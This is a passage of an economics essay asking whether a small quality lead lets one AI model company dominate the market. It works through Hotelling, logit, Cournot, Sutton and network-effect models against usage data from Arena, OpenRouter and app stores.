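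He also said that one model would take everything if it were "better than everybody else with massive distance". He said it would be "game set match" if a model were more widely used than any other, saw all the data and kept learning from it. He doubts that this will happen in every field, country and type of customer at once.

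## How much market share an edge buys

The single winner Nadella describes would need a massive lead, while the takeover argument holds that a very small one is enough. Both can be right, because the outcome depends on the size of the lead relative to how much buyers' tastes differ. Hotelling's model quantifies that comparison.

### Two sellers at the ends of a line

Hotelling pictured buyers spread evenly along a street, who have to walk to the shops. For AI models, the street can stand for taste. People who love A's writing style live at one end, next to A, and people who love B's live at the other. Those with no preference live in the middle.

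Let the street be one unit long. A buyer at distance x from A bears a cost of tx when buying from A and t(1 − x) when buying from B. The number t measures how strongly tastes differ: it is the extra amount that the keenest fans of either model would pay to avoid the other. A's model is also better by D dollars, and all buyers agree on that. Call A's price a and B's price b, both measured above a marginal cost that is the same for the two sellers. A buyer is indifferent when

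D − a − tx = −b − t(1 − x).

Everyone closer to A than this buyer chooses A, so solving for x gives A's share:

x = 1/2 + (D − a + b) / (2t).

If t is $10, D is $1 and prices are equal, A gets 55 percent of the customers. But A can earn more by raising its price a little and giving up a few of them. A's profit is highest when a = (t + D + b)/2, and B's when b = (t − D + a)/2. Solving the two equations together gives

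a = t + D/3, b = t − D/3, x = 1/2 + D/(6t).

A now charges $10.33 and B charges $9.67, and A's share is 51.7 percent. A's price is 67 cents higher than B's, which leaves 33 cents of its one-dollar edge to attract customers.

| D as a multiple of t | A's customers at equal prices | A's customers once both set prices | A's share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 51.7% | 53.3% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 58.3% | 66.2% |
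| 1 | 100% | 66.7% | 80% |
| 1.5 | 100% | 75% | 90% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column assumes that marginal cost is close to zero. When D is 1.5 times t, A reaches 90 percent of revenue, which counts as a takeover, though B still has a quarter of the customers. To win every customer, A needs a D of three times t.

Bertrand competition is the case where t is zero, so any edge is enough. An edge worth 1 percent of the product's value can take a whole market if tastes differ by even less. The formula also assumes that buyers are evenly spaced. If most of them live near the middle of the street, a small edge wins more of them than the formula predicts.

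### Many sellers

For markets with more than two sellers, economists often use the logit model. Each buyer's valuation of each product includes a random personal element, and the buyer picks the product that comes out highest. If vᵢ is the average value of product i minus its price, its share is

exp(vᵢ/μ) / [exp(v₁/μ) + exp(v₂/μ) + … + exp(vₙ/μ)].

Here μ, the taste unit, measures in dollars how widely the personal element varies. Suppose two sellers charge the same price and A's edge is worth $1. If μ is $10, the gap between them is 0.1 taste units and A gets 52.5 percent of the market. If tastes converge until μ is $1, A gets 73.1 percent. If μ falls to 33 cents, the gap is 3 taste units and A gets 95.3 percent, although its model is no better than before.

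A leader's market share also shrinks as the number of rivals grows. A seller that is 3 taste units ahead of nine equally good rivals gets only 69 percent of the market, because each rival suits a few buyers unusually well.

### How far users of AI disagree

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) estimates a more elaborate logit model from votes on Arena. It uses about 128,000 English-language comparisons from 2024 and 2025, and another AI model scored every answer for accuracy from 0 to 10.

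Accuracy mattered most to voters, but mainly at the low end of the scale. When two answers are otherwise alike, the average voter picks one scored 7 out of 10 for accuracy over one scored 3 in 73 percent of cases, but picks a 10 over a 7 in only 57 percent. When two answers are equal in accuracy and style, the one from a model that scores ten points higher on a benchmark index wins 53 percent of the time. The models averaged 44 on that index.

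Users disagreed more about style. The average user slightly prefers an answer with a table, but 42 percent prefer one without. The average user also mildly likes emoji, but 46 percent dislike them.

A model that wins 53 percent of comparisons can get much more than 53 percent of the market, because the win rate partly reflects luck in individual answers. Fradkin and colleagues find that two answers from the same model to the same prompt vary about as much as one model's advantage over another on that prompt. If buyers have a 53 percent chance of preferring model A's answer to model B's in each comparison, a buyer who tries each model once will often choose the worse one, but a buyer who compares 1,000 pairs of answers will prefer A overall about 97 percent of the time. If all buyers had the same tastes and tested this thoroughly, nearly all of them would choose A.

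Lasting disagreement between users can keep the market divided. The researchers simulated users with the tastes they had estimated and limited each one to a single model out of ten. For 53 percent of them, the best choice differed from the best choice for the average user. A takeover would require much more agreement. The figure may be too high, because differences between people and changes in one person's mood look the same in the votes. The estimates also leave out prices and brands, since Arena's users pay nothing and don't know which company's model wrote an answer until they have voted.

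### What businesses buy

The most detailed evidence on paying customers comes from OpenRouter, the leading aggregator, which passes requests from software developers to hundreds of models. The 2026 journal version of the study by Demirer and colleagues relies on OpenRouter's data, and their 2025 working paper adds records of what firms used on Microsoft Azure. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of the economy, since many are start-ups and programming made up nearly half of recent use.

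Open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed models with the same benchmark scores, yet they had about 25 percent of tokens in January 2025, 45 percent in August and 25 percent again in December. If buyers cared only about those scores and price, closed models would have sold almost nothing. At a tenth of the price, a quarter of the tokens would bring in only about 3 percent of the revenue. Demirer and colleagues suggest that closed models may still sell because benchmarks miss real differences in ability, or because buyers value open models less due to weaker brands, privacy worries and lack of support.

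The leading model also varied with the task. In late 2025, Google's models led in just over half of the dozen categories of use. Programmers had preferred Anthropic's models until xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap, fast coding model. The average price paid per million tokens of input ranged from $1.40 for search engine optimisation to $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work. It is hard to guess which users will pay more, since the law firm in the earlier example seemed likely to pay extra for accuracy.

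Most tokens didn't go to the best models. On an index where the top model scored above 0.7, nine tenths of tokens went to models scoring about 0.6 or less. But buyers do move to better models as prices fall. The median score, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025, according to the journal version, as quoted by asator in *LLMs werden radikal billiger*.

Individual uses were much more concentrated than OpenRouter as a whole. The concentration index was between 3,000 and 5,000 for many categories, including programming, health and marketing, but it approached 8,000 for translation. One seller with about 89 percent of tokens would produce that figure, which is just short of takeover level. Translation users also chose the least capable models of any category, so a large lead in general ability can't explain the concentration. Across OpenRouter, the largest company's share moved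 between roughly 25 and 50 percent over the year, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each led at some point.

*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, is consistent with this. It describes hobbyists who favor cheap models and businesses that pay high prices for critical work, and concludes that models are not yet a commodity. OpenRouter has an interest in that conclusion, because an aggregator is most useful when customers want many different models.

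### Do buyers switch when something better appears?

Many companies host exactly the same open-weight models, which allows an unusually clean test of the effect of price. Bertrand's argument predicts that the cheapest host gets all the business. Demirer and colleagues estimate from day-to-day price changes that a host processes only about 1.1 percent more tokens when it cuts its price by 1 percent. Hosts also differ in speed, reliability, nationality and what they do with customers' data, and buyers evidently care about some of these differences.

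The estimate probably understates how much a lasting price difference would affect sales. If sales responded that weakly to price, a host would make the most profit by charging about ten times its marginal cost, which is hard to believe when as many as 20 others offer the same model. Few customers check prices every day, but many more would notice a gap that lasted for months.

New releases offer a similar test of how quality affects market share. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose. Use of OpenAI's and Google's leading models hardly changed. Google's fast and cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash grew quickly without visibly reducing use of other models. Grok Code Fast 1 gained a huge share within a week, partly because it was free in a popular coding app, while use of Claude 4 Sonnet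 stayed on its earlier trend.

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) gives an example of users staying with a model that cost more and scored lower than a rival. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens, and the version that doesn't reason at length before answering scored 60.4 percent on a coding benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9 percent, yet Claude remained ahead in use on OpenRouter. Gemini had been out for only a few weeks, and Google limited how much developers could use the early version, so some may have wanted to use it more than they could.

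These comparisons cover about 20 days on either side of a release and assume that nothing else changed then. They can also miss lost growth. If Claude's use would have grown by 10 percent but a rival's launch held it to 5 percent, a chart would still show Claude's use rising.

Buyers may stay with a product because they like it or because switching is inconvenient. In *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us*, MIT FutureTech researchers say they were surprised that older models on OpenRouter retain users, since switching models there is very easy. They suggest that testing a replacement is expensive, or that developers have built their software around one model's behavior. Either would be a switching cost, which would protect a leader as much as a follower.

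The evidence for multi-homing is limited. On Azure, the share of firms that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to about 50 percent in mid-2025. Most of those firms still put over 90 percent of their use into a single model, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as experimentation. Nearly all the popular models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI, so a firm using two models often had only one supplier. Fradkin finds rival companies' models side by side in four popular apps, but each app has many users, and each user might use only one model.

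### Launches in the market for phone apps

Consumers choose differently from software developers. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, by Cohen, Hage-Youssef and colleagues, uses worldwide phone-app data on seven AI assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. It compares the 30 days before each of 15 major launches with the 30 days after. The total number of daily users rose every time, by 13.7 percent on average. ChatGPT gained users when Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude gained users when OpenAI launched its o3 model.

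The study concludes that launches expand the market more than they take users from rivals, but it warns that the data can't establish cause. Some of the 30-day windows overlap, so the same growth counts toward more than one launch. The market was also growing fast anyway, and the study gives no comparison growth rate for months without a launch.

ChatGPT's market share fell from 89 to 79 percent even as its daily users rose from 122 million to 392 million. If it had kept its original share, it would have ended with about 50 million more daily users.

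Market shares look very different when measured by revenue instead of users. In December 2025, Claude had about 2.5 million daily users and earned 7.6 cents a day from each, while Gemini had over 60 million and earned less than a fifth of a cent from each. Together they took in about $300,000 a day through the app stores. ChatGPT took in more than $9 million a day, roughly 97 percent of the three companies' total. Unless the other four assistants earned more than about $700,000 a day combined, ChatGPT was above the 90 percent line in this narrow market. These figures exclude business contracts and whatever Google earns indirectly from Gemini. Cohen and colleagues attribute ChatGPT's position to having come first, not to a slightly better model.

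Consumers can also move for reasons that benchmarks don't measure. In late February 2026, millions of people turned to Claude in protest at OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon, according to *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2026). OpenAI's active users stayed about level, while Anthropic's rose sharply. Daniel McCarthy, who co-wrote the app study, sees this as more evidence that the market expands. The episode is also evidence that many users could switch within days.

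### When the leader runs out of room

The business school reports that Anthropic then tightened usage caps as demand outgrew its computing capacity.

The economist Francis Edgeworth showed in 1897 that Bertrand's argument fails when neither seller can serve the whole market. Suppose there are 100 customers and A and B can each serve 60. A can undercut B and sell out, but 40 customers still have to buy from B, so B doesn't need to match A's price and can charge them much more than its cost. Once it does, A can raise its price too and still sell out. B may then find it worthwhile to undercut A, so prices can go up and down indefinitely without either seller taking the market.

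In 1983 David Kreps and José Scheinkman analysed sellers who first choose how much capacity to build and then compete on price. Under their assumptions, including that sellers serve the most eager buyers first, the outcome is the same as in Cournot's model. Neither seller builds enough to supply everyone, since the extra capacity would only push prices down.

This makes a small edge worth much less. Suppose that in the earlier example, A's $0.98 and B's $1.00 are the costs of building each unit of capacity, and that the market price starts at $10 and falls by $1 for every million units the two sell. In Cournot's model, A then sells 3.01 million units and B sells 2.99 million. A's two-cent edge gives it 50.2 percent of sales, compared with all of them under Bertrand's assumptions.

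Which result fits AI depends on how quickly companies can add computing power. When Anthropic runs short, it has to limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer and possibly more expensive computing power elsewhere, according to an analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* says that recent limits frustrated many of Anthropic's customers. Building far ahead of demand is also risky. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has committed to billions of dollars of computing power, while its customers can leave at any time.

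In June 2026 OpenAI tried to win business customers from Anthropic by offering two free months of Codex, its coding tool, and software for switching in one click, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic Coding War* (2026). Within hours, Anthropic raised the weekly limits on its own tool, Claude Code, by 50 percent until mid-July. A company with no spare computing power could hardly have done that so fast, so at least some of the earlier limit was probably a business decision. These reports show that a leader in AI can run short of computing power, but they don't show how much market share it loses as a result, because none of them counts the customers who went to a rival when Anthropic lacked capacity.

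### Routers

Buyers' ignorance and inertia protect a slightly worse seller. A router, which is software that selects an AI model for each request, can remove both, so it might bring the AI market closer to Bertrand's.

A small lead probably does become total dominance among hosts of the same model. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) proposes a router that sends each request to the cheapest host that currently passes a quality check. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) notes that some platforms already lower prices by making providers compete on price. If most customers used such a router, a host that was 1 percent cheaper than the others could win nearly all their requests until it ran out of capacity.

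Between different models, how much market share a lead brings depends on the information the router has. Fradkin, Si and Zervas simulated this with ten models, ignoring price. A platform that must choose one model for everyone sends all requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro. A router with access to each prompt and all ten answers, but only the average user's tastes, chooses Gemini for 61 percent of prompts. When the router also has data on the individual user's tastes, Gemini's share falls to 29 percent. Grouping the shares in this last case by company gives a concentration index of about 1,620, roughly that of six equal sellers.

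The personalised router also chose models with lower benchmark scores than Gemini, averaging 63 against Gemini's 70. Users still preferred its choice to Gemini's answer 65 percent of the time. By these estimates, a small lead in general ability matters less when matching is better.

But a leader can imitate much of that variety. The researchers told Gemini what each user liked, such as short answers or tables, and estimated that users would prefer the result to its ordinary answer 68 percent of the time. That is about as good as having all ten models to choose from. Differences in style therefore protect a rival only weakly if the leading model can change its style on request. A router that could choose among six models' ordinary and adapted answers did better still, winning 77 percent of the time.

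The personalised router is also expensive, since it needs ten answers to deliver one. Routers that chose a model in advance, using tastes learned from 40 earlier choices, beat Gemini only 54 percent of the time. Fradkin and colleagues add that power might shift to whoever runs the router, because its fees and default rankings would steer traffic among the models. One company could therefore dominate routing even in a market with six model companies.

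### The experiment that would settle it

Votes, token counts and launch dates don't show what buyers would do if a lead changed slightly and nothing else did. To measure substitution, Demirer and colleagues would ideally give some randomly chosen users access to a model and withhold it from others. That would reveal what fraction of the customers a seller loses go to each rival. Fradkin singles out this fraction, called the diversion ratio, as especially important.

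An aggregator could run the experiment over several months, long enough for customers to test alternatives and rewrite their software. It would hide A's model from one random group and charge other groups slightly different prices for it. After restoring the hidden model, the aggregator would count how many customers returned to it, to estimate how much switching costs keep customers from changing models.

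Hotelling's t would be estimated from the price groups. In a market with two sellers, if a 10-cent increase in A's price lowers A's share by half a percentage point while B's price stays the same, t is $10, and a one-dollar edge gives A 51.7 percent of customers. If the same increase lowers A's share by 10 percentage points, t is 50 cents, and the one-dollar edge gives A 83 percent of customers and, if marginal cost is near zero, 96 percent of revenue.

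## What it costs to stay at the frontier

A company can keep nearly half the customers and still lose too much money to stay in the market. In Hotelling's model with a one-dollar edge and strong differences in taste (t = $10), A gets 51.7 percent of customers at $10.33 each and B gets 48.3 percent at $9.67. If the market has 100 million customers, A earns $534 million above its marginal costs and B earns $467 million. Suppose each company must spend $500 million on training to keep its model up to date. A makes a profit of $34 million, while B loses $33 million and will eventually give up. A then has the whole market, although it never had more than 52 percent of customers while B was competing.

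Large fixed costs can let a company with a small lead take over the market, even when buyers disagree about which model is better. Whether this happens depends on how many companies' fixed costs the market's revenue can cover.

### Falling average cost

In the earlier example, where training a model costs $1 billion and each batch of a million tokens costs $1, the market is a natural monopoly. One company can supply a billion batches for $2 billion, while two companies that each train a model and sell half the batches spend a total of $3 billion.

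The saving per batch from having one company instead of two shrinks as the market grows. At 100 billion batches, the average cost is $1.01 with one company and $1.02 with two equal ones. A customer with even a slight preference for B's model would pay the extra cent.

The number of companies that survive also depends on how they compete. Sheldon (2008), in *The Biotechnology Sector*, works through two cases. Under Bertrand competition only one can survive, because two would compete away the money needed to cover their fixed costs. In Cournot's model, by contrast, there is room for several. If customers spend a total of S, each of N equal sellers receives S/N and keeps 1/N of that after paying its marginal costs, so it earns S/N². It can stay only if this covers its fixed cost F, and the market therefore supports

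N = √(S/F)

sellers. With S at $100 billion and F at $1 billion, that is 10. If customers spend four times as much, it is 20.

A lone seller might still have to keep its price low for fear of newcomers. Stiglitz (1987) describes this argument, known as the contestability doctrine, but points out that most spending on research and development can't be recovered if a firm leaves the market. That weakens the threat of new competition in AI, where a newcomer could lose its whole training budget if the incumbent cut its price.

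### Why a bigger market may not have room for more sellers

*Natural Oligopolies* (Shaked and Sutton, 1983) proves that in some markets growth does not make room for more companies, however low the fixed costs are. The formula above, by contrast, implies that AI's rapid growth should keep making room for more of them.

In Shaked and Sutton's model, sellers have already paid to develop products of different quality and now compete on price. Buyers agree on which products are better, but richer buyers will pay more for quality. If all buyers would also rank the products in the same order when each was priced at its marginal cost, only a limited number of sellers can charge more than marginal cost and still sell anything. That limit depends on buyers' tastes and incomes, not on the number of buyers or the particular qualities on offer. Shaked and Sutton expect the condition to hold where companies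 improve quality mainly through R&D, because marginal cost then rises little with quality.

In their model, a small edge in quality earns a surprisingly large reward. Suppose marginal cost is zero, buyers' incomes range evenly from $60,000 to $200,000, and models A, B and C have qualities of 100, 99 and 98. A buyer's satisfaction is the model's quality multiplied by the income left after paying for it. A then charges about $1,133 and B about $269. Everyone with an income above $86,700 chooses A, which gives it 81 percent of customers and 95 percent of revenue. Nobody would choose C even if it were free, because even the poorest buyer gets more satisfaction from B (99 × 59,731, or 5.91 million) than from a free C (98 × 60,000, or 5.88 million). These prices and shares would be the same with ten times as many buyers, as long as the distribution of incomes didn't change.

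A's 1 percent lead would pass the test for a takeover if it lasted three years. B survives only because A prefers to charge rich buyers a high price. A would have to cut its price to about $600 to win the poorest buyers as well, and it would earn less.

The result depends on how widely incomes vary. With zero marginal cost and evenly spread incomes, the second seller needs buyers who earn less than half the highest income, the third less than a quarter, and the fourth less than an eighth. In the example, C would need customers who earn less than $50,000, and there are none. If incomes started at $20,000, up to four sellers could survive. *Natural Oligopoly with an Unlimited Number of Firms* analyses a market where buyers' willingness to pay varies so much that the number of sellers keeps rising as the market grows.

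The limit on the number of sellers can also disappear if better products cost much more to supply. Some buyers would then choose a worse product if every product were priced at its marginal cost, and the market would work like Hotelling's street, where there is always room for another seller between two existing ones. This exception matters in AI because larger models generally cost more to run.

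### Fixed costs that companies choose

Shaked and Sutton took product qualities as given. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), Sutton asked what happens when companies decide how much to spend on quality. Some sunk costs, such as the price of the smallest efficient factory, are exogenous, meaning that technology sets them. Others, such as advertising and research, are endogenous, meaning that each company chooses them.

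In the version Sheldon presents, companies pay a set-up cost to enter, choose how much to spend on quality, and then compete as in Cournot's model. When the market grows, being slightly better than rivals becomes more valuable, so every company spends more on quality. The higher fixed costs use up the revenue that would have supported newcomers.

Let γ be the percentage by which a company must raise its research spending to improve quality by 1 percent, once that spending is far larger than the set-up cost. In a very large market, the number of sellers N settles where

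N + 1/N − 2 = γ/2.

| Extra research spending for 1 percent more quality (γ) | Sellers in a very large market |
|---|---|
| 2 percent | 2.6 |
| 4 percent | 3.7 |
| 10 percent | 6.9 |
| 20 percent | 11.9 |

With γ at 4, each seller spends about $7 billion in a $100 billion market and about $72 billion in a $1 trillion market, but the number of sellers is the same. Since γ has to be greater than 1, the formula always gives more than two sellers. However, Sutton calls his approach a theory of bounds. It gives only the minimum concentration of a market, so it doesn't rule out a single seller.

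*El análisis de la estructura de los mercados* (Fariñas, 2009) contrasts two histories from a study that tested the theory on 20 food and drink industries in six countries. Salt and sugar are nearly uniform products with high set-up costs relative to the size of the market. In some countries these industries began with many producers, who cut prices whenever demand fell, until closures and mergers left only a few. In the American frozen food industry, which began in the 1930s, many companies entered and then tried to outspend one another on advertising. Mid-ranked companies became less profitable, and a small group with well-known brands gained large shares. Market growth should eventually make room for more salt producers, but not for more big frozen food brands.

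### One market or many

Some industries spend heavily on research and still have many sellers. Sutton's *Technology and Market Structure* (1998) explains this by allowing an industry to contain several lines of research, each leading to its own products.

Suppose ten companies each sell $1 billion of products a year, spend $100 million on research and use a different technology. One of them raises its research budget to $1 billion. If its improved product also suits the other nine companies' customers, its sales might rise to $5 billion. At a margin of 50 percent before research costs, it earns an extra $2 billion for an extra $900 million of research. But if most of those customers need something its technology can't do, its sales might rise only to $1.2 billion, and the same research earns it an extra $100 million. In the first case, its rivals have to spend more or leave the market. In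 the second, all ten companies can carry on as before.

Sutton calls the strength of this effect alpha. In a review of the book, Vahaly defines it as the ratio of a new entrant's profitability to what existing companies spend on R&D. Alpha is high when research greatly increases what buyers will pay, and when success on one line of research also wins customers from the others. The second condition holds if buyers see the products as close substitutes, or if the same research improves several products.

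Nobody can measure alpha directly, so the theory relies on two observable figures. One is R&D spending as a share of sales. If it is high, research must be effective at winning customers, or companies wouldn't keep paying for it. The other is h, the share of the industry's revenue that comes from its largest class of product. h is 1 if the industry has a single class of product and 0.1 if it has ten equal classes.

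Heavy research spending forces concentration only when h is also high. If h is low, a company can lead in its own class without taking customers from other classes. If research spending is low, a high h makes no difference, because outspending rivals wins few customers and new sellers can keep entering as the market grows. *Innovation and Market Structure* (Marín and Siotis, 2007) tested these predictions on the chemical industry and found strong support for them.

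Industrial flowmeters, which measure how fast a liquid or gas moves through a pipe, are one of Sutton's favourite examples of an industry with separate lines of research. According to *Technological concentrations* (2000), a Times Higher Education review of Sutton's book, flowmeter makers use as many as nine technologies, including electromagnetic and ultrasonic ones. Electromagnetic meters work only with liquids that conduct electricity, so a maker can't win over an oil refinery by improving them. Pharmaceuticals also have a low alpha despite heavy research spending, because a better heart drug takes no patients from an asthma drug.

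Genetically modified crops may belong at the other end. Sheldon reports that US biotechnology companies spent 71.4 percent of their product sales on R&D from 1996 to 2000, compared with 10.5 percent in drugs and medicines. To develop a new crop, a company needed genes, methods for inserting them and high-quality seed lines, and large companies bought many start-ups to get all three. Six companies then ran more than 80 percent of US trials. That figure measures trials rather than sales, and Sheldon presents the fit with the theory only as plausible. Even so, an industry that spent this heavily on research had six large companies rather than one.

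The theory's weak point is deciding what counts as one industry. The reviewers in Times Higher Education argue that a maker of ultrasonic flowmeters may worry more about companies that use ultrasound in other products than about makers of other flowmeters. They also note that small firms have dominated machine tools for two centuries. A company that makes lathes for sewing-machine factories can easily start making lathes for bicycle factories, but would struggle to make grinding tools.

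### One model for many uses

AI models look like a case of high alpha, because the same training improves a model for many uses. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) points out that one model can edit text, plan holidays, find errors in computer code and give health advice. This produces economies of scope, meaning one company can serve several uses more cheaply than separate companies could.

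Suppose it costs $1 billion to train a general model and $20 million to adapt it to each use. One company can serve ten uses for $1.2 billion, while ten specialists that each train and adapt their own general model spend $10.2 billion in total. AI test scores share a general factor, which suggests that progress on one ability usually comes with progress on others.

A specialist can avoid most of this disadvantage if its customers need only a small model, or if it adapts an open-weight model that someone else paid to train. Adapting the open-weight model costs $20 million, the same as the big company pays to add that use. The specialist may also have better data. Korinek and Vipra expect a manufacturer to gain most from a model adapted with its own production records, which no AI company can collect from the internet.

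Buyers' needs divide the market further. Many buyers, including most of OpenRouter's customers, don't need the best model. A customer who needs cheap translation won't switch to a model that is better at advanced mathematics but costs ten times as much. So h may be high among buyers who want the most capable model, but much lower for the AI market overall.

### From natural monopoly to fierce competition

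Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the most capable models tend toward natural monopoly because training costs are high, marginal costs are low, and data, talent and computing power are scarce. But they expected strong competition among models behind the frontier. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear technical lead.

Fourteen months later, Korinek and Vipra described fierce competition at the frontier. Sixteen developers had passed the original GPT-4 in Arena's ratings. OpenAI still ranked first, but voters were expected to prefer its best model to Google's only 55 percent of the time, and to fourth-place Anthropic's 58 percent of the time. Elon Musk's xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating a given amount of text by 92 percent in less than 20 months, and many observers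 thought the leading companies' prices barely covered their marginal costs.

They kept the argument about costs, and still expected economies of scale and scope to push the market toward concentration later. The two accounts are compatible. If prices only just cover marginal costs, nobody recovers the cost of training, and the number of sellers has to fall unless prices or sales rise. Salt producers went through the same sequence of price cuts, closures and mergers. AI showed early signs of it in 2024, when Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai.

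More investors were willing to fund companies trying to catch up than the 2023 argument implied. Training costs keep out companies that can't raise the money, but at least four companies were able to raise it.

### How many frontier companies can AI revenue support?

Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the computing used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million. They also cite a long-run trend in which spending on frontier training runs roughly triples every year (a factor of 3.09). If that trend continued, the computing to train a frontier model would cost about $1.2 billion in 2025 and $3.8 billion in 2026. These projections cover only the final training run, not trial runs or salaries.

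Korinek and Vipra write that, by simple extrapolation, models could cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade. Starting from the Gemini estimate, the spending trend reaches about $350 billion in 2030 and passes $1 trillion in 2031. They also warn that this growth must slow at some point, because no industry can grow faster than the whole economy forever.

By Pejic's figures, Anthropic and OpenAI together had revenue of $27 billion in the third quarter, or $108 billion a year at that rate. If each company's only fixed cost is one frontier training run a year, at the $3.8 billion projected for 2026, the Cournot formula implies that the market supports √(108/3.8), or about five sellers. If trial runs, research staff and failed projects bring each company's yearly cost to $38 billion, the market supports only one. These results are not forecasts, because the calculation leaves out Google's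 and xAI's revenue and treats all sellers as equal. But they show that the number of sellers depends heavily on the full cost of staying at the frontier, which is far less certain than the cost of one training run.

The number of companies near the top has changed less than their costs. In November 2024 OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic held the first four places on Arena, within 54 points of one another. In March 2026 the same four were within 22 points, although on the trend above the cost of a training run had risen about 4.5 times. Sutton's 1991 model predicts that the number of sellers stays stable as spending rises, and four sellers would correspond to a γ of 4.5. But sixteen months is a short test. Ratings also don't show whether all four companies can keep paying these costs, and Pejic thinks only two can.

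### Which of Sutton's cases is AI?

A longer record of revenue and spending would show whether AI's fixed costs are exogenous or endogenous. If they are exogenous, meaning technology sets the cost of a competitive model, four times the revenue should support about twice as many frontier companies. If they are endogenous, meaning companies choose how much to spend as they try to outdo each other, their spending should rise roughly in line with revenue while the number of companies stays the same.

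Alpha is harder to judge, because most new models are only modest improvements. The launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly affected the use of rivals' leading models on OpenRouter, which suggests a low alpha. But that launch doesn't show what would happen if a company outspent every rival several times over.

A better test would be for one company to spend, say, five times as much as anyone else on a general model and sell it at close to its rivals' price. If specialists in translation, legal work and coding then lost most of their customers over the next year or two, AI would be one market with a high alpha, and rivals would have to match the spending or leave. If the specialists kept most of their customers, AI would be more like the flowmeter market, and even a very expensive lead in general ability would win only part of the market.

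## Whether a lead feeds on itself

In the demand models, the size of A's lead is fixed. A takeover is much more plausible if being ahead helps A get further ahead.

A one-line model separates the two forces at work:

next period's gap = this period's gap × (1 + r − c).

Here r is reinforcement, the rate at which A's lead widens itself, and c is catch-up, the rate at which B closes the gap by copying A or finding its own improvements. If r is 0.10 and c is 0.05, the gap grows by 5 percent each period and doubles in about 14 periods. If the two values are swapped, the gap halves in about 14 periods.

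In the logit model, a lead of 0.1 taste units gave A 52.5 percent of the market, and a lead of 3 gave it 95.3 percent. A lead that grows 5 percent per period takes 70 periods to go from 0.1 to 3, which is nearly six years if a period is a month and 17 years if it is a quarter.

The two rates can also change as the gap changes. Suppose r stays at 0.10, but c is 0.10 times the gap in taste units, because B has more to copy when A's lead is bigger. The gap then stops growing at one taste unit, where A has 73 percent of the market. So a lead can feed on itself for years without A taking over the market.

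### Network effects

The same market can end up with one seller or several, depending on what buyers expect. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) proves this in a model where the products differ only in their number of users. Buyers value both the product itself and the network they expect it to have. Sellers choose how much to sell, as in Cournot's model, and in equilibrium the buyers' expectations come true.

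Suppose firms A and B have no production costs, and a network of n users adds 12√n dollars to the product's value for each user. Without the network, one buyer values the product at $100, the next at $99, and so on down. If everyone expects A to have the whole market, A sells to 114 people at $114 each, and B would have to pay people $14 to take its product. If everyone expects an even split, A and B each sell to 66 people at $66.

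A can win this market without any advantage. A small advantage might still decide the outcome if it convinces buyers that everyone else will choose A.

If the two products are compatible, so that their users form one network, only the even split remains possible. Katz and Shapiro find that companies with large networks therefore tend to oppose compatibility, while those with small networks favor it. Sometimes the smaller company can make its product compatible without the larger one's cooperation, as Honeywell did in the 1960s with a program that let its computers run software made for IBM's.

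Direct network effects in AI look weak, since a chatbot's answers don't improve just because a user's friends use it too. Popular models may attract more tools from outside developers, which would be an indirect effect. But aggregators, much like Honeywell's program, let software written for one connection work with many companies' models.

### How differing tastes delay lock-in

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models a market in which buyers arrive one at a time, in random order. Half naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B, and each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it.

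Suppose some buyers prefer product A and others prefer product B, each would pay $10 extra for their favorite, and every new user adds 10 cents to a product's value. Once A is more than 100 users ahead, its larger network is worth more than $10 extra, so even buyers who prefer B choose A from then on.

Starting from zero, lock-in takes about 10,000 buyers on average. At that point A may have only 5,050 users to B's 4,950, yet B never makes another sale. If tastes are twice as strong, at $20, the required lead doubles to 200 users and the average wait quadruples to about 40,000 buyers. Differing tastes delay lock-in here but don't prevent it, as long as the benefits keep rising with adoption.

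The effect of a small edge depends on the kind of edge. In Arthur's model, if everyone values A at $1 more than B, A needs a lead of just over 90 users to lock in the market, while B needs just over 110. This gives A a 55 percent chance of getting all future customers, whereas the same edge in Hotelling's model gave A 55 percent of the customers at equal prices.

Now suppose neither product is better, but 51 percent of arriving buyers prefer A. A formula in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* gives A about a 98 percent chance of winning. The chance is this high because the small bias in tastes adds up over thousands of buyers, by which point luck has mostly averaged out.

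Arthur (1983) points out in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* that both products can survive if the benefits of adoption level off. If more users stop adding value once a product has 150, both products will almost certainly reach that size before either gets 100 users ahead. After that, people who prefer B lose no network benefits by choosing it.

Nobody owns the technologies in Arthur's model, so nobody can cut prices to escape lock-in. If a company owned B and A were 150 users ahead, the company could win back B's fans with a price cut of just over $5, but the cut needed would grow with every sale of A.

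### Practice and effort

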